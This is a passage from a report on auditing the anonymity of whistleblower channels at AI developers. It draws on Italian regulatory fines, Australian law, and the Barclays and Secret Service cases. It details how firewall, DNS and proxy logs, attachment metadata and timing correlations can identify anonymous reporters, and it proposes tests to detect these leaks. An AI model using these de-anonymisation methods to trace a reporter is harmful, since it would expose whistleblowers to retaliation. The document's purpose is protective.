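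Homewood and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including on-site viewing, redaction and a record of which files the reviewer reads, mainly to protect the company's secrets. For a reporting channel, the vendor should keep that record, because a developer that held it could see which cases interested the auditor. Homewood and colleagues also suggest appointing an employee to coordinate the review. That person should book rooms and arrange system access without seeing any request that mentions a particular case.

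Choosing interviewees from case files can expose reporters even if nobody mentions a report. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom have reported something. A manager with no other information would give each employee a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of the two. The auditor interviews both reporters and adds 18 randomly chosen colleagues as cover. If the manager learns how the auditor drew up the list, the chance for each person on it rises to 10 per cent. Adding more colleagues would help, but it is safer to select everyone from the staff directory without looking at the cases.

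Asking for volunteers avoids that problem but can expose reporters who come forward. During METR's review, Anthropic posted an open call for interviewees on Slack, the company's messaging system, and let METR contact volunteers and other employees privately. This gave volunteers some cover, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. An open call on a company system is reasonable for questions about AI training, but somebody who has secretly reported a manager would be unwise to answer one.

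Past reporters could be reached through the platform instead. The vendor would send the same invitation to every case inbox, with a link to a form that the auditor runs, because replies through the ordinary inbox would reach the case manager, who might learn something new about the writer. Nowers and Terracol recommend gathering feedback from people who have used a whistleblowing system, and an auditor could use that feedback to learn whether anyone had confronted them. But some reporters will have lost their passwords or left the company, so the auditor could learn of failures from the replies but not how common they are.

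Working papers are the notes and evidence an auditor keeps to support an opinion. A leaked spreadsheet listing interviewees beside case numbers would do more damage than the original reports, because it would link people to cases, which the channel was meant to prevent. The auditor should give each case a random code, record only the result of each check, and never write down a suspected name. If a key linking codes to cases is unavoidable, the vendor can hold it and delete it on an agreed date. The auditor should also mask case details in the draft report before the developer reads it. METR's non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's document before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, but a similar review of a channel audit would show case details to the company's staff.

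Published counts can expose people in small teams. Nowers and Terracol suggest replacing low numbers with ranges such as "1–3", and giving exact figures only above three or five. Readers can sometimes still work out the exact figure by subtraction. If an audit report gives a total of nine cases, attributes six to research, and lists the only other team, security, as "1–3", readers can tell that security had three. To prevent this, the auditor would have to give the total as a range too, or combine the two teams.

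Their scheme also lists "none" separately, so readers can infer that a team marked "1–3" has at least one reporter, which reveals a lot in a team of four. A range of "0–3" would be safer. The same problem could arise with statements like the one Anthropic gave METR. Saying that nobody has reported anything exposes no one, but if the company declines to answer the next year, readers will guess that somebody has.

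### What the law asks of an auditor who learns a name

Even with these precautions, an auditor may discover who a reporter is. Australia has detailed rules for that situation. *Information Sheet 246*, updated in April 2026 by the country's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), explains what the Corporations Act requires of a company's auditors. The rules apply to members of both internal and external audit teams. A whistleblower can report anonymously and directly to any of them and receive the Act's protections.

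An auditor who receives such a report must not disclose the whistleblower's identity, or information from the report likely to reveal it, unless the law authorises it. That can rule out telling even the audit partner or the rest of the team. Breaking the rule is a criminal offence and can bring a civil penalty. The Act separately forbids punishing people because someone believes or suspects they have reported, so it also protects colleagues who are wrongly suspected.

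Suppose an engineer tells a junior auditor during an interview that a manager has been asking who filed a safety report. The auditor may pass on the allegation, but needs the engineer's consent to say who made it. Without consent, the auditor may identify the engineer only to ASIC, the prudential regulator or the federal police, or to a lawyer for advice about the whistleblower rules.

An "investigation defence" also covers sharing details that might identify someone, but not the identity itself. It applies only if the auditor needs to share the details to investigate the whistleblower's concern and has first taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk of identification, such as removing the person's job title and team. An audit of the channel's anonymity doesn't investigate the concern, so the defence probably wouldn't cover sharing case details within the audit team. ASIC accepts that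 an auditor may need to disclose an identity to ensure the quality of an audit, but advises discussing this with the whistleblower and getting their consent.

Auditors can also be liable for involvement in a breach by the company they are auditing, so an auditor who pressed a case manager to hand over unmasked files might be liable too. A security firm that tests a reporting channel may not count as part of the company's audit team. If it doesn't, an employee who confided in one of its testers might lack the protection that a report to an auditor would bring. The developer and the firm should settle this before the first interview and tell staff the answer.

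Outside Australia, a developer could write the Australian limits into the auditor's contract, including the ban on telling the partner, although a contractual ban is weaker than a legal one.

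## Where does a report leave traces on its way to the investigator?

A web form that asks for no name can still expose a reporter if the employer's network records who opened it. Italy's data protection regulator found this fault at a hospital in Perugia and at Bologna airport, and fined both. The cases arose under European privacy law and neither involved AI, but staff at an AI developer reach a reporting platform through the same kinds of equipment.

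### What inspectors found in Perugia and Bologna

The Perugia case came from a series of inspections of the whistleblowing applications that Italian employers use most. According to the regulator's annual report, Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2022* (2023), the inspectors examined both the hospital and the company that supplied its application. The systems through which people reached the application were misconfigured and stored browsing data that could identify anyone who used it, including potential whistleblowers. According to a summary of the decision on the EDPB's website, this data was in the logs of a firewall, a device that controls traffic between an internal network and the internet.

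The hospital had also not told staff how it would handle their data. It had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the formal risk analysis that EU law requires before some uses of personal data. The inspectors also criticised the handling of login credentials when the officer who received reports handed over to a successor. The supplier, ISWEB, had hired an outside company to host the application without telling the hospital or giving the company specific instructions about the data.

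On 7 April 2022 the regulator fined the hospital and ISWEB €40,000 each. The risk that the logs could expose a future reporter was enough for a fine. According to DataGuidance's *Italy* (2022), the system contained no reports when the inspectors looked, and the regulator took the hospital's cooperation into account when setting the fine.

In its decision of 10 June 2021, the Italian data protection regulator fined Bologna airport €40,000 and its supplier, aiComply, €20,000, as MLex's *Bologna airport, data processor aiComply get Italian GDPR fines* (2021) reported. The application did not use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and its database held the reports unencrypted. The airport's firewall also logged visits to the application from any device on the company network, including personal ones. Each entry included the IP address and, because the firewall drew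 on the company's staff directory, the user name. The airport kept the entries for 90 days. These technical details come from Hintbox's *Italian data protection supervisory authority*, a blog post by a vendor of rival software.

Global Law Experts' *Whistleblowing* points out that this logging undid the other measures that protected reporters' identities. Encryption would not have solved the problem, because a firewall can record who connects to a site even if it can't read what they send.

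The airport argued that the data was of "little use" to third parties and that the likelihood of a threat was "extremely low". It had skipped the impact assessment because it handled few reports, and it objected to the cost. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the regulator was not convinced but might have decided differently, or at least set a lower fine, if the airport had put its reasoning into a formal assessment.

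The airport's points were weak arguments about anonymity anyway. Reporters mostly fear people inside the company, who could use the data to trace them. Tracing is also easier when there are few reports. If only one employee opened the application in the week a report arrived, that employee is the obvious suspect, and the firewall log contains their name.

The published accounts of the two cases don't mention anyone using the logs to find a reporter, but they show that a vendor can build its application carefully and still be unable to provide anonymity. WhistleblowingIT, a project of the company Whistleblowing Solutions and Transparency International's Italian branch, offers public bodies a free reporting platform. It sets the platform not to log IP addresses or browser details, but it cannot control a customer's firewall. In its guide for employers, *Adempimenti in termini di trattamento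 dei dati personali* (2024), it therefore tells them to stop their firewalls and web filters from recording visits to the platform. It considers this particularly important where staff can open the platform only from the internal network, since they then cannot avoid the logs.

### Drawing the route and following a report

Neither employer could have given an auditor an accurate account of its own channel. The hospital had left the application out of its register of data processing and did not know about ISWEB's hosting company. In Bologna, aiComply had failed to tell the airport about two subcontractors. A diagram based on these employers' documents would have left out companies that handled the data.

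Data-flow tracing guards against such gaps by comparing the documents with what happens to an actual report. The auditor first draws the report's route from the reporting policy, the vendor's contract and list of subcontractors, network diagrams and the data deletion schedule. The drawing has a box for each system or person that handles the report and an arrow for each transfer, labelled with what data moves, who stores it and for how long.

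An impact assessment is a useful source for the diagram, but the auditor should check who wrote it. Garante Privacy's *Parere sugli schemi di “Linee guida in materia di whistleblowing”* (2025), an opinion on draft guidelines for internal channels, confirms that the employer must carry out the assessment, although the vendor may help and supply documents. A vendor can describe its own platform but usually knows little about a customer's network. An assessment copied from the vendor would probably miss the fault that the inspectors found in Perugia.

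Next, a volunteer submits a test report and notes the time of every step, from looking for the form to reading the last reply. The report includes a phrase that appears nowhere else in the company, such as the name of a fictitious project, and an attachment with a false author name. The auditor asks the owner of each system for every record that mentions the volunteer's device, the phrase or the false name, and adds the results to the diagram. One senior person outside the channel needs to know about the test, so that investigators don't spend weeks looking into the fictitious project.

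This exercise shows only which records exist, because the auditor knows from the start who sent the report. The auditor needs a tracing test to find out whether someone without that knowledge could identify the sender.

An empty search result could mean that the company does not log visits to the reporting platform or that the auditor received the wrong log. To tell these apart, the volunteer can open an ordinary website from the same device a few minutes before opening the reporting form. If the firewall log shows only the visit to the ordinary website, the company has probably excluded the platform from logging. If it shows neither visit, the search has failed and the auditor has learned nothing about the platform.

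The US Justice Department recommends something similar to check whether a hotline is effective. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which prosecutors use to judge companies under investigation, asks whether a company periodically tests its hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish". A company could give a good answer without looking at any network logs. Following a report is an established way to test whether a channel works, but using it to test anonymity is still a proposal. The Italian inspections at least show that outsiders can find the relevant records when they have the power to ask for them.

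A single test report covers only one way of reporting, so the auditor should repeat the test from a company laptop in the office and at home, from a personal phone on the office Wi-Fi and on mobile data, and by telephone. The table lists what to look for.

| Stage | Possible trace | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the form | Intranet page views, short-link clicks, search history | Analytics settings and the entries for the volunteer's visit |
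| Connecting | Logs from the laptop, DNS, proxy, VPN and firewall | Entries for the volunteer's device, and how long the company keeps them |
| Submitting | Form fields, cookies, requests to other websites | A full capture of what the browser sends |
| Attaching a file | Author name, editing history, location of a photo | The file as the case manager receives it |
| Telephoning | Call records, recording, transcript | Phone bill, vendor's call record, name of any transcription firm |
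| Notifying the case manager | E-mail with the time, case number or text | The e-mail itself and a list of who can open the mailbox |
| Investigating | Exports, tickets, chat messages | Results of a search for the invented phrase |
| Backing up | Copies that survive deletion | A trial restoration, with a search for the phrase |
| Returning for updates | New connection records at each visit | The same logs for every visit |

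### Before the reporter has written anything

Employees leave some of the most revealing traces before they file a report. They have usually signed in by the time they reach the intranet, so its analytics can attach a name to each page view. Internal search tools may also store queries with names. At an AI developer, a worried employee might well ask the company's own chatbot how to report anonymously, and the chat history would then store the question with the employee's name. The volunteer should therefore look for the form as a newcomer would, rather than start from an address the auditor supplied.

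To open the form, the browser first sends the site's name to a DNS server, which returns a network address. On an office network, the company usually chooses that server and can log each request. HTTPS does little to hide the visit, because the site's name normally remains visible to the network.

A proxy, a server that relays web traffic, can sometimes record much more, including the text of a report. If a company installs its own security certificate on the laptops it manages, the proxy can decrypt HTTPS traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The auditor can check for this in a minute by opening the form on a company laptop and looking at the certificate the browser displays. If the company issued the certificate, its equipment is decrypting the connection.

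Taking the work laptop home may not help, because many companies require a VPN, an encrypted connection that can route the laptop's traffic back through the company network. Monitoring software and browser extensions run on the laptop itself, so they work anywhere, and an extension with permission to read web pages can read a report while the employee is still typing it. A personal phone avoids the laptop's software, but on the office Wi-Fi its traffic still passes through the company network, as the Bologna case shows. A personal phone on mobile data avoids the company's equipment, unless the company also manages the phone.

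Browsing records can be kept for a long time. Garante Privacy (2025) describes an Italian regional government whose internet logs went back 12 months. In a separate complaint to Garante Privacy, an employee of the city of Bolzano alleged that the city had monitored individual staff members' website visits, and reported receiving notice of disciplinary proceedings. An investigation at an AI developer could easily start months after a report arrives, and 12 months of logs would still include the reporter's visit.

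A developer can deal with connection logs in two ways. It can exclude the reporting platform from every log, which barely weakens security because it affects one known site, but the exclusion has to work in the laptop software, the DNS server, the proxy and the firewall. Or it can tell staff plainly to report from a personal device on an outside connection, which is easier to get right but makes anonymity depend on the reporter following the instructions. In the second case, the auditor should check that employees see the instructions before they open the form, because opening it on a company laptop creates a record.

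### Submitting the report

Auditors can capture the browser's traffic to see whether the form sends anything the reporter did not type. Cookies can connect a visit with an earlier one, and a page may load fonts or analytics scripts from other companies, each of which receives the visitor's IP address. Training e-mails often track who clicks by giving each recipient a link with a unique code. If the form's address includes that code, the code may be sent with the report even when the reporter gives no name.

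Attachments are riskier because office software commonly writes the author's name into a document, and a phone may store in a photo the place where it was taken. If the case manager opens the test report's attachment and finds the false author name in the file's properties, the platform does not remove such data. Removing it still leaves the company's own record of who downloaded the document, which the auditor should request separately.

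Telephone reports avoid web logs but create other records. A call from a company phone may appear on an itemised bill. In the United States, the owner of a toll-free line can often see the caller's number even if the caller has blocked it. The vendor may record the call, and the recording may go to a transcription company that doesn't appear in the developer's documents. The auditor should find out whether the case manager can play the recording, since a colleague may recognise the voice. If the case manager receives only a written summary, the auditor should ask when the vendor deletes the audio.

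### After the report arrives

The platform typically alerts the case manager by e-mail. An alert with only a link reveals little more than the time, but if it includes the report's text, a copy sits in the company's mail system, where an assistant with access to the mailbox can read it. *New whistleblowing guidelines reviewed by the Italian Data Protection Authority* (Erboli, 2025) lists e-mail risks among the main issues in the new Italian guidelines.

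E-mail also exposes any reporter who writes directly to the case manager, even if nobody reads the message. According to the annual report of Garante Privacy, the Italian regulator, it found in 2022 that a region had kept e-mail metadata for 180 days and had monitored employees who wrote to a particular trade union. The metadata alone showed who had contacted the union, which was sensitive information.

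An investigation creates more copies of the report. The case manager may download it as a PDF, open a ticket in the HR system and paste a paragraph into a chat with an engineer. Each copy has its own access rights and deletion date. The invented phrase is most useful here, because searching for it across mail, chat, shared files and ticketing systems can find copies that nobody remembered making. The search can miss scanned documents and paraphrases, so the auditor should also ask everyone who handled the report what they did with it.

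Deleting the case from the platform may leave all of these copies and the backups in place. Italian law requires employers to delete a report and its documents within five years of telling the reporter the outcome, as Garante Privacy notes. To test deletion, the auditor can ask the vendor and the developer to delete the test report, wait until the stated backup retention period has passed, and then restore a recent backup and search for the phrase. This takes months in some companies, so the auditor should schedule it at the start.

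The reporter, meanwhile, has to keep returning to the channel. With California's monthly updates, a reporter who follows a six-month investigation will connect at least seven times, including the original submission. If the company keeps firewall logs for 90 days, as Bologna airport did, the log can contain three of those visits at once. Repeated visits point to the reporter more strongly than a single visit does, because colleagues may open the page out of curiosity but few will return every month. The case number and password work from any device, so a person who reported safely from a personal phone can still leave a trace by checking for a reply at work. An auditor who stops following the test report once it arrives would miss this.

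### An exercise with OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* is detailed enough for a reader to try the first step, drawing a report's route from a document. Its section on how to report and its list of resources both link to openai.integrityline.com, an outside platform. The page with the promise about metadata links instead to go/integrity, an internal link. An employee who reads that page because they are worried about exposure would find the internal link beside the reassurance.

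The policy doesn't specify what go/integrity opens, which may be the outside platform or an internal page about it. It also doesn't specify whether OpenAI records who uses the link, so an auditor would have to find out before faulting the company. OpenAI might keep no record, count clicks without names, or log each click under the employee's account. The auditor would ask for the link's destination, the settings of the server that handles it and the retention period for its logs. A volunteer would then click go/integrity and another internal link at noted times, and the auditor would look for both clicks in the logs.

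Replacing the short link with the outside address would remove one possible trace but create another. The outside address contains the company's name and the words "integrity line", so a single DNS log entry would be enough to show that an employee had visited OpenAI's reporting platform. Both links in the published file also begin with "http" rather than "https". Reports may still be encrypted, since websites and browsers commonly switch to HTTPS automatically, but after the Bologna case an auditor should confirm that the switch happens.

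The diagram needs a separate branch for contractors. OpenAI asks members of its extended workforce to report first to their own employer, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That employer informs OpenAI "as appropriate". A contractor's report could therefore begin in another company's system, which the promise about the Integrity Line does not cover.

The policy also creates a difficulty for reporters who want to attach evidence. It lists taking OpenAI's documents outside the company's IT system, "unless protected by law", as an example of misconduct. A researcher who uploads an evaluation report from a company laptop may leave a record of the upload. To send it from a personal device, the researcher must first move the file off the company's systems, which may trigger a security alert and, if the legal exception doesn't apply, break the policy. An auditor should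 ask OpenAI which device it expects anonymous reporters to use, then send a test attachment that way and check what traces it leaves.

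## Who can read the records, or combine them?

Once auditors know which records a report creates, they can use an access review to find out who can open each one. Auditors routinely do these reviews on tax, payroll and banking systems, and public guidance explains how. Using them on an AI developer's reporting channel is still a proposal, but failures at US government agencies and a British bank suggest what an auditor might find.

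### Listing every account

The auditor needs a list of accounts for every system that holds part of the trail, including the vendor's platform, the mailbox that receives alerts and the network logs. Each list should come from the system itself, since a manager's summary may show only who should have access. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, published by the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress (GAO), tells auditors to inspect a "system-generated list of accounts" and to consider how reliable it is. The auditor can check reliability by watching an administrator produce the list and keeping a copy of the query.

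An accounting firm's guide, Frazier & Deeter's *8 Steps to Implementing Streamlined, Audit-Ready User Access Reviews*, also recommends keeping the query and explaining any accounts left out, such as read-only ones. A read-only account is fairly harmless in a payroll audit because its owner can't pay anyone, but it matters as much as any other account in a reporting channel, where its owner can identify someone just by reading the records.

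The platform's own list of users will miss some people who can read the records. GAO describes three ways to reach a database: through the application, directly, or through the underlying operating system. A case manager uses the application, but a vendor engineer may be able to query the database or copy its files from the server. The auditor should ask the vendor for a list of the people who have each kind of access.

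Next, auditors compare the accounts with the roles that the reporting policy names. Some kinds of account need a closer look even when they seem to match.

| Account | Why it matters | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Can often grant itself access to cases | Who holds it and who approved it |
| Shared | The log can't show which person used it | Whether the password changed each time someone left the group |
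| Emergency | May bypass the normal approval process | The reason for each use |
| Service | Lets software, including AI agents, read records | Which people can see what the software retrieves |
| Delegate | Holiday cover may outlast the holiday | Who appointed the delegate, and the end date |
| Departed staff | May still work | Active accounts against HR's list of leavers |

*The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found several of these problems in one database at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The database is in a cloud that the Treasury runs, much as a developer's reports sit on a vendor's platform. The IRS managed none of the database's 14 approved accounts with elevated powers through the system that its own policy required. IRS staff said a Treasury security centre monitored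 these accounts but could not produce evidence. Someone had also logged in with an unapproved account with elevated powers, after an error in a manual process.

Some users could still log in after the IRS had withdrawn their permissions, because the notice never reached the team responsible for removing their access. Several did log in, although TIGTA found no unauthorised access to taxpayer records in the logs. The IRS could not disable inactive accounts itself and had to wait for the Treasury to do it, which happened monthly and took another two weeks. A developer that relies on its vendor to close accounts could face the same delay.

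Suspended staff are easy to overlook because they haven't left the company. GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) found that the IRS did not consistently remove access for employees on administrative leave. At an AI developer, a manager suspended because of a report might still be able to read it.

### Has anyone gone looking?

An account list shows only who could have tried to identify a reporter, so the auditor also needs the history of searches and exports to find out whether anyone did.

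A case at the US Secret Service shows how much access logs can add to a list of who has access. In 2015, while a congressional committee was investigating the agency, some of its employees looked up the 2003 job application of the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz. According to The Washington Times (2016), 5,414 employees had access to the database, and each could see everything in it. An access review alone would have left all of them as suspects. Roll Call's *Secret Service Criticism Made Chaffetz a Target* (2015) reported that investigators narrowed them to 45 people, who had opened Chaffetz's information about 60 times between 24 March and 2 April. A log entry can show that someone opened a file, but usually not why or whom they told. Investigators also searched the agency's e-mail and held more than 50 interviews, according to the inspector general's own account, DHS OIG (2015).

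The investigators could search for Chaffetz by name, but an auditor has no name to search for when the reporter is anonymous, and has to look for the queries that someone trying to identify the reporter would make. These include searches of the network logs for the platform's web address, searches of mail and documents for phrases from a report, and exports of door or VPN records for the minutes before a report arrived. The auditor should ask for the text of the queries but not the results, which could reveal the reporter. Some matches will have ordinary explanations, such as a security analyst looking up the platform's address to check a suspicious link, so the auditor should ask for the ticket or instruction behind each search.

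At an AI developer, the search history should also include prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a story by The Information, based on one source, about how OpenAI's security team looks for people who leak to the press. The team gives a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and e-mail. The tool finds files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and the article doesn't connect the tool with the Integrity Line. But someone could use such a tool in the same way with an anonymous report. The auditor should ask who can use such tools, whether company rules forbid entering reports, and how long the company keeps the prompts.

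### Can the people in the log change it?

A clean search history proves little if the people whose searches it records can edit it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) that privileged users who are themselves subject to audit may block logging or modify the records. CSF Tools reproduces the passage in *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*.

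Open Security Architecture lists NIST's remedies, which include storing logs on a separate system, using cryptography to make changes detectable, and writing logs to media that nobody can overwrite. NIST assigns separate storage and cryptographic protection only to its highest security level, so a developer could meet the moderate level without either.

The auditor can ask an administrator to search for an invented phrase, then try to delete the log entry for that search and switch off logging. The auditor records whether each attempt fails and whether anyone outside the administrator's team receives an alert.

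It also matters who reviews the logs. TIGTA (2023) found that the administrators of one IRS system were reviewing their own logs, and that the IRS could not produce seven of 13 weekly log summaries. According to Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management*, the IRS replied that it classed these administrators as security specialists and that a Justice Department security officer also reviewed the logs. TIGTA disagreed because the administrators could create users and switch access on and off. An auditor of a reporting channel should likewise judge people's roles by what they can do on the system, not by their job titles.

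### Two records that name nobody

Even if every account is in order, someone may still identify a reporter by combining records. Suppose a developer has 1,500 employees, and its reporting platform shows the case manager that a report arrived at 14:07 but doesn't show a name or IP address. The company's network logs show that three company devices contacted the platform in the preceding ten minutes, but not what anyone wrote. Anyone with both records can cut the anonymity set from 1,500 people to three, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 0.07 per cent to 33 per cent. If one of the devices belongs to the case manager, who uses the same platform, two suspects remain and the chance is 50 per cent.

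A review of who can access either system alone could find nothing wrong, because every account holder might be authorized. The auditor therefore has to list, for each pair of records, everyone who can open both or get both by asking.

These figures assume that the reporter used a company device. Suppose a manager who has seen the log thinks it equally likely that the reporter used a personal phone, in which case none of the three suspects made the report. Each suspect still has about a 17 per cent chance of being the reporter, which is above the 10 per cent limit in the sample criterion.

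The developer can change the result in several ways. The table assumes that 40 company devices, each with a different owner, contact the platform during the day, and that the observer knows nothing else.

| Change | Possible reporters | Best guess right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 33% | None |
| Platform shows only the date | 40 | 2.5% | Investigators can't tell whether the report came before or after an event that day |
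| Platform delivers the day's reports at midnight | 40 | 2.5% | An urgent warning may wait almost a day |
| Network logs exclude the platform | 1,500 | 0.07% | Security staff can't see who sends stolen files out through the form |
| Reporter uses a personal device and an outside connection | 1,500 | 0.07% | The reporter must get any evidence off company systems |

Hiding the hour on the platform won't help if the case manager receives an e-mail alert at 14:08, so the developer has to delay the alert as well. A fixed delay doesn't work, because an observer who knows that every report arrives 24 hours late can subtract 24 hours. Releasing all the day's reports together avoids this. Urgent reports could take a separate route without a delay, provided that the form warns reporters that this route reveals when they submitted the report.

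Coarser times also protect a single message much better than a long correspondence. Suppose the reporter answers a question on another day, when 40 devices again contact the platform. If the other visitors are random, only about one of the 39 from the first day will also appear on the second (39 × 39 ÷ 1,499 ≈ 1). After a third message on a third day, the reporter will usually be the only person on all three lists. In some kinds of case, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about retaliation, and this follow-up adds another date. Excluding the platform from the logs avoids this problem, as does using a personal device every time.

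Exclusion conflicts with ordinary security practice. GAO expects logs to show when an event happened, where it came from and who was involved, so the security team should approve the exception in writing. As a compromise, the company could record how much data goes to the platform each day without recording which devices sent it. The team could then still spot an unusually large transfer, but not tell who made it. GAO also wants organisations to convert logs from different systems into a single format, which helps analysts spot an intruder but would also make it easier to match a report with a device.

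### Who can obtain both records?

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person controls all of it. In a reporting channel, no one should be able to both read reports and search network and device logs. GAO says this separation protects against abuse "without collusion". It won't stop two people who cooperate, or an executive who can give orders to both.

In June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received an anonymous letter about a recruit and about the earlier conduct of the chief executive, James Staley. According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the PRA, one of the UK's bank regulators, Staley told Group Security to identify the author, then dropped the attempt after senior colleagues advised against it. In July Staley wrongly concluded that Compliance no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing, and told Security to resume without informing Compliance. According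 to WealthBriefing, the bank's chief information security officer had enlisted a cybersecurity intelligence analyst to help. The PRA fined Staley £321,230.

Barclays' policy should have prevented this. It allowed staff to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the allegations were false and malicious, and in practice Compliance made that decision. But Staley believed the author was an outsider whom the policy didn't cover, and Compliance did not control Security. At an AI developer, the auditor should ask whether Security must refuse a request to identify a reporter unless Compliance or the board has approved it in writing, and then ask to see past requests, including any that Security refused.

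At OpenAI, intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies count as misconduct, and Security may lead misconduct investigations. A report that a team deliberately skipped a required test could therefore go to Security. That is a reasonable choice and doesn't imply that anyone would misuse network, device or door records. An auditor would ask whether the assigned investigator can search those records while the case is open, and who has to approve a search. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a report, so the auditor would also ask whether that check considers access to the records. If the investigation needs records about the accused, a colleague who hasn't read the report could run the search and pass on only the relevant entries.

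Anthropic's policy limits access to its reporting platform to the case manager and authorised delegates. This rule is easier to test, because the developer's accounts on the platform should belong only to those people. The auditor would ask who authorises a delegate, how many there are, when their access ends and whether any of them can also search network logs. *Effective User Access Reviews*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, says a system's owner can delegate access reviews but remains accountable for them. At Anthropic, a delegate who did the review would be checking their own account, so someone else should do it. The auditor would also ask who can open copies that the case manager has exported.

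### How long does the risk last?

Two records can be combined only while both exist. If the platform keeps a report's arrival time for five years and the network log keeps each entry for 90 days, someone trying to identify the reporter has 90 days from each visit to match the two. The developer could shorten this to a week by deleting only the log's entries for visits to the platform after seven days. Deleting the whole log that early would conflict with GAO's advice to keep logs long enough to investigate security incidents.

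By contrast, the company should keep the search history for at least the time between audits. If the history expires after 90 days and the auditor comes once a year, someone could trace a reporter in January and the evidence would be gone by June.

To check deletion, a volunteer opens the reporting form on a known date, and the auditor searches for the visit just before and just after the log's stated expiry. The first search should find the entry and the second should not. Both searches should include archives and any central store that receives copies of the log. An empty result may still be misleading, because a search can miss records that exist. Accounting Today's *TIGTA faults IRS on data security, cloud security* describes an audit of the IRS in which searches covering more than 90 days of login records returned incomplete results. Officials had not found the cause by April 2024. An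 auditor who searched a whole year of those records could have mistaken a faulty search for deletion. It is safer to run several searches, each covering a short period, and to include an event that should still be in the log.

A legal hold can suspend the deletion of logs. It is an instruction, usually from a company's lawyers, to keep records that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. OpenAI lists failing to keep records under a legal hold as misconduct, so an employee who deleted a held log on schedule could face discipline. Suppose a company normally deletes logs after 90 days, and a reporter opens the form on 1 March. On 30 April, the lawyers place a hold on all network logs because of an unrelated security breach. If the hold lasts two years, the record of the reporter's visit survives for 26 months.

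The auditor should ask the legal department which logs are under legal hold and since when, without asking about the dispute behind the hold. The lawyers may be able to exempt records of visits to the reporting platform, though the law sometimes forbids this. A developer that never logs these visits has no such records to exempt.

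## Can a test report be traced to the person who sent it?

An access review shows who could combine two records, but not whether combining them would correctly identify the sender. An auditor can test this by having volunteers submit test reports and asking a separate team to work out who sent each one. So far, this kind of test has only been proposed for reporting channels. A vendor is more likely to give the auditor the results of a penetration test, which checks whether an attacker can break into the system, not whether reports can be traced to their senders.

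### What penetration tests leave out

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system to see whether they can break in or gain powers they should not have. A tracing team uses access that people at the company already hold, so it doesn't need to break in. For example, even if Bologna airport's firewall had kept attackers out, an administrator could still have looked up who had opened the reporting form.

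Security testers may even ask for more logging. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024) on SecureDrop, an open-source system through which sources send documents to news organisations, lists "insufficient logging and monitoring" among the points to improve. But the testers recognised that privacy rules out ordinary corporate monitoring products for SecureDrop. A tester examining a developer's whole network might not make that exception for the reporting website.

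Some penetration tests examine anonymity. GlobaLeaks, an open-source whistleblowing platform, lists seven audits between 2013 and 2024 on its page *Security audits*. ISGroup's *Surface Analysis and Network Penetration Test* (2024) examined the platform from the outside, as penetration tests usually do, and found an exposed administrative interface. For *Penetration Test Report*, Grönke and Bointon (2022) set aside six to eight days to look for traces that remain after a whistleblower has used the platform. They found that the page title changed with the user's activity, so the browser history could reveal that someone had opened a report. Error messages e-mailed to administrators could also contain a user's submissions and browser details, and GlobaLeaks removed that error reporting.

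The latest review looked further into what insiders can do. In June 2026, two ISGroup researchers used AI models to read the GlobaLeaks source code, spending about $3,140 on the models. *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (Ongaro and Fiorillo, 2026) explains that they counted it as a fault if someone who receives reports could exceed their access or weaken a whistleblower's anonymity. They confirmed 29 vulnerabilities, in addition to 12 ways to overload the system. One vulnerability let a recipient recover an attachment that was supposed to stay masked. Another let recipients change the names shown to the custodian, who approves requests to see a source's identity. A recipient could use this to trick the custodian into revealing the identity to the wrong person. GlobaLeaks (2026) announced that it had fixed all the confirmed vulnerabilities, but ISGroup's work did not include checking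 the fixes.

Ongaro and Fiorillo excluded hosting, individual customers' installations, and administrators who use only the authority they have been given. That is reasonable for a review of software, but a tracing test has to start with what they left out.

Other published tests also have gaps, and none covered an employer's network. 7ASecurity checked what data SecureDrop's servers collect about sources and found that the servers discard the usual web logs. X41's *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026) covered only the laptop that journalists use, and excluded the server and the website for sources. 7ASecurity's test of CoverDrop, a system for contacting journalists through a newspaper's app, excluded The Guardian's own apps.

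### Designing a tracing test

The closest precedent is a test by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Before it published tables from the 2011 census, it asked some of its own staff to try to identify people in them. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes how these "friendly intruders" worked through set scenarios, such as finding themselves or someone they knew, and could also follow their own ideas. They had to state how confident they were in each claim.

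Tudor and colleagues contrast this with penetration testing, where a single breach usually counts as failure. The office had swapped some households' records between areas, so an apparent identification could be false. It therefore judged the tables by the share of claims that were correct and, at a minimum, expected most to be wrong. A reporting channel needs a much stricter limit. The tracing team also needs company records, whereas the census intruders had only public information and personal knowledge.

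Suppose the auditor recruits 40 volunteers from across the company. Thirty send a report each, and the other ten open the form and leave without sending anything. The ten are included so that visiting the form doesn't by itself identify someone as a sender.

The vendor sets up a copy of the form at a new address, with the same settings as the real one. The developer gives the copy any logging exclusions that cover the real address. The tracing team can then search the logs for visits to the copy without coming across anyone who has used the real form. The test uses no real reports, because their writers have not agreed to it and a successful trace would expose them. The copy's logging exclusion might work while the real one is broken, so the auditor should compare the two sets of settings and follow at least one known test report through the real form.

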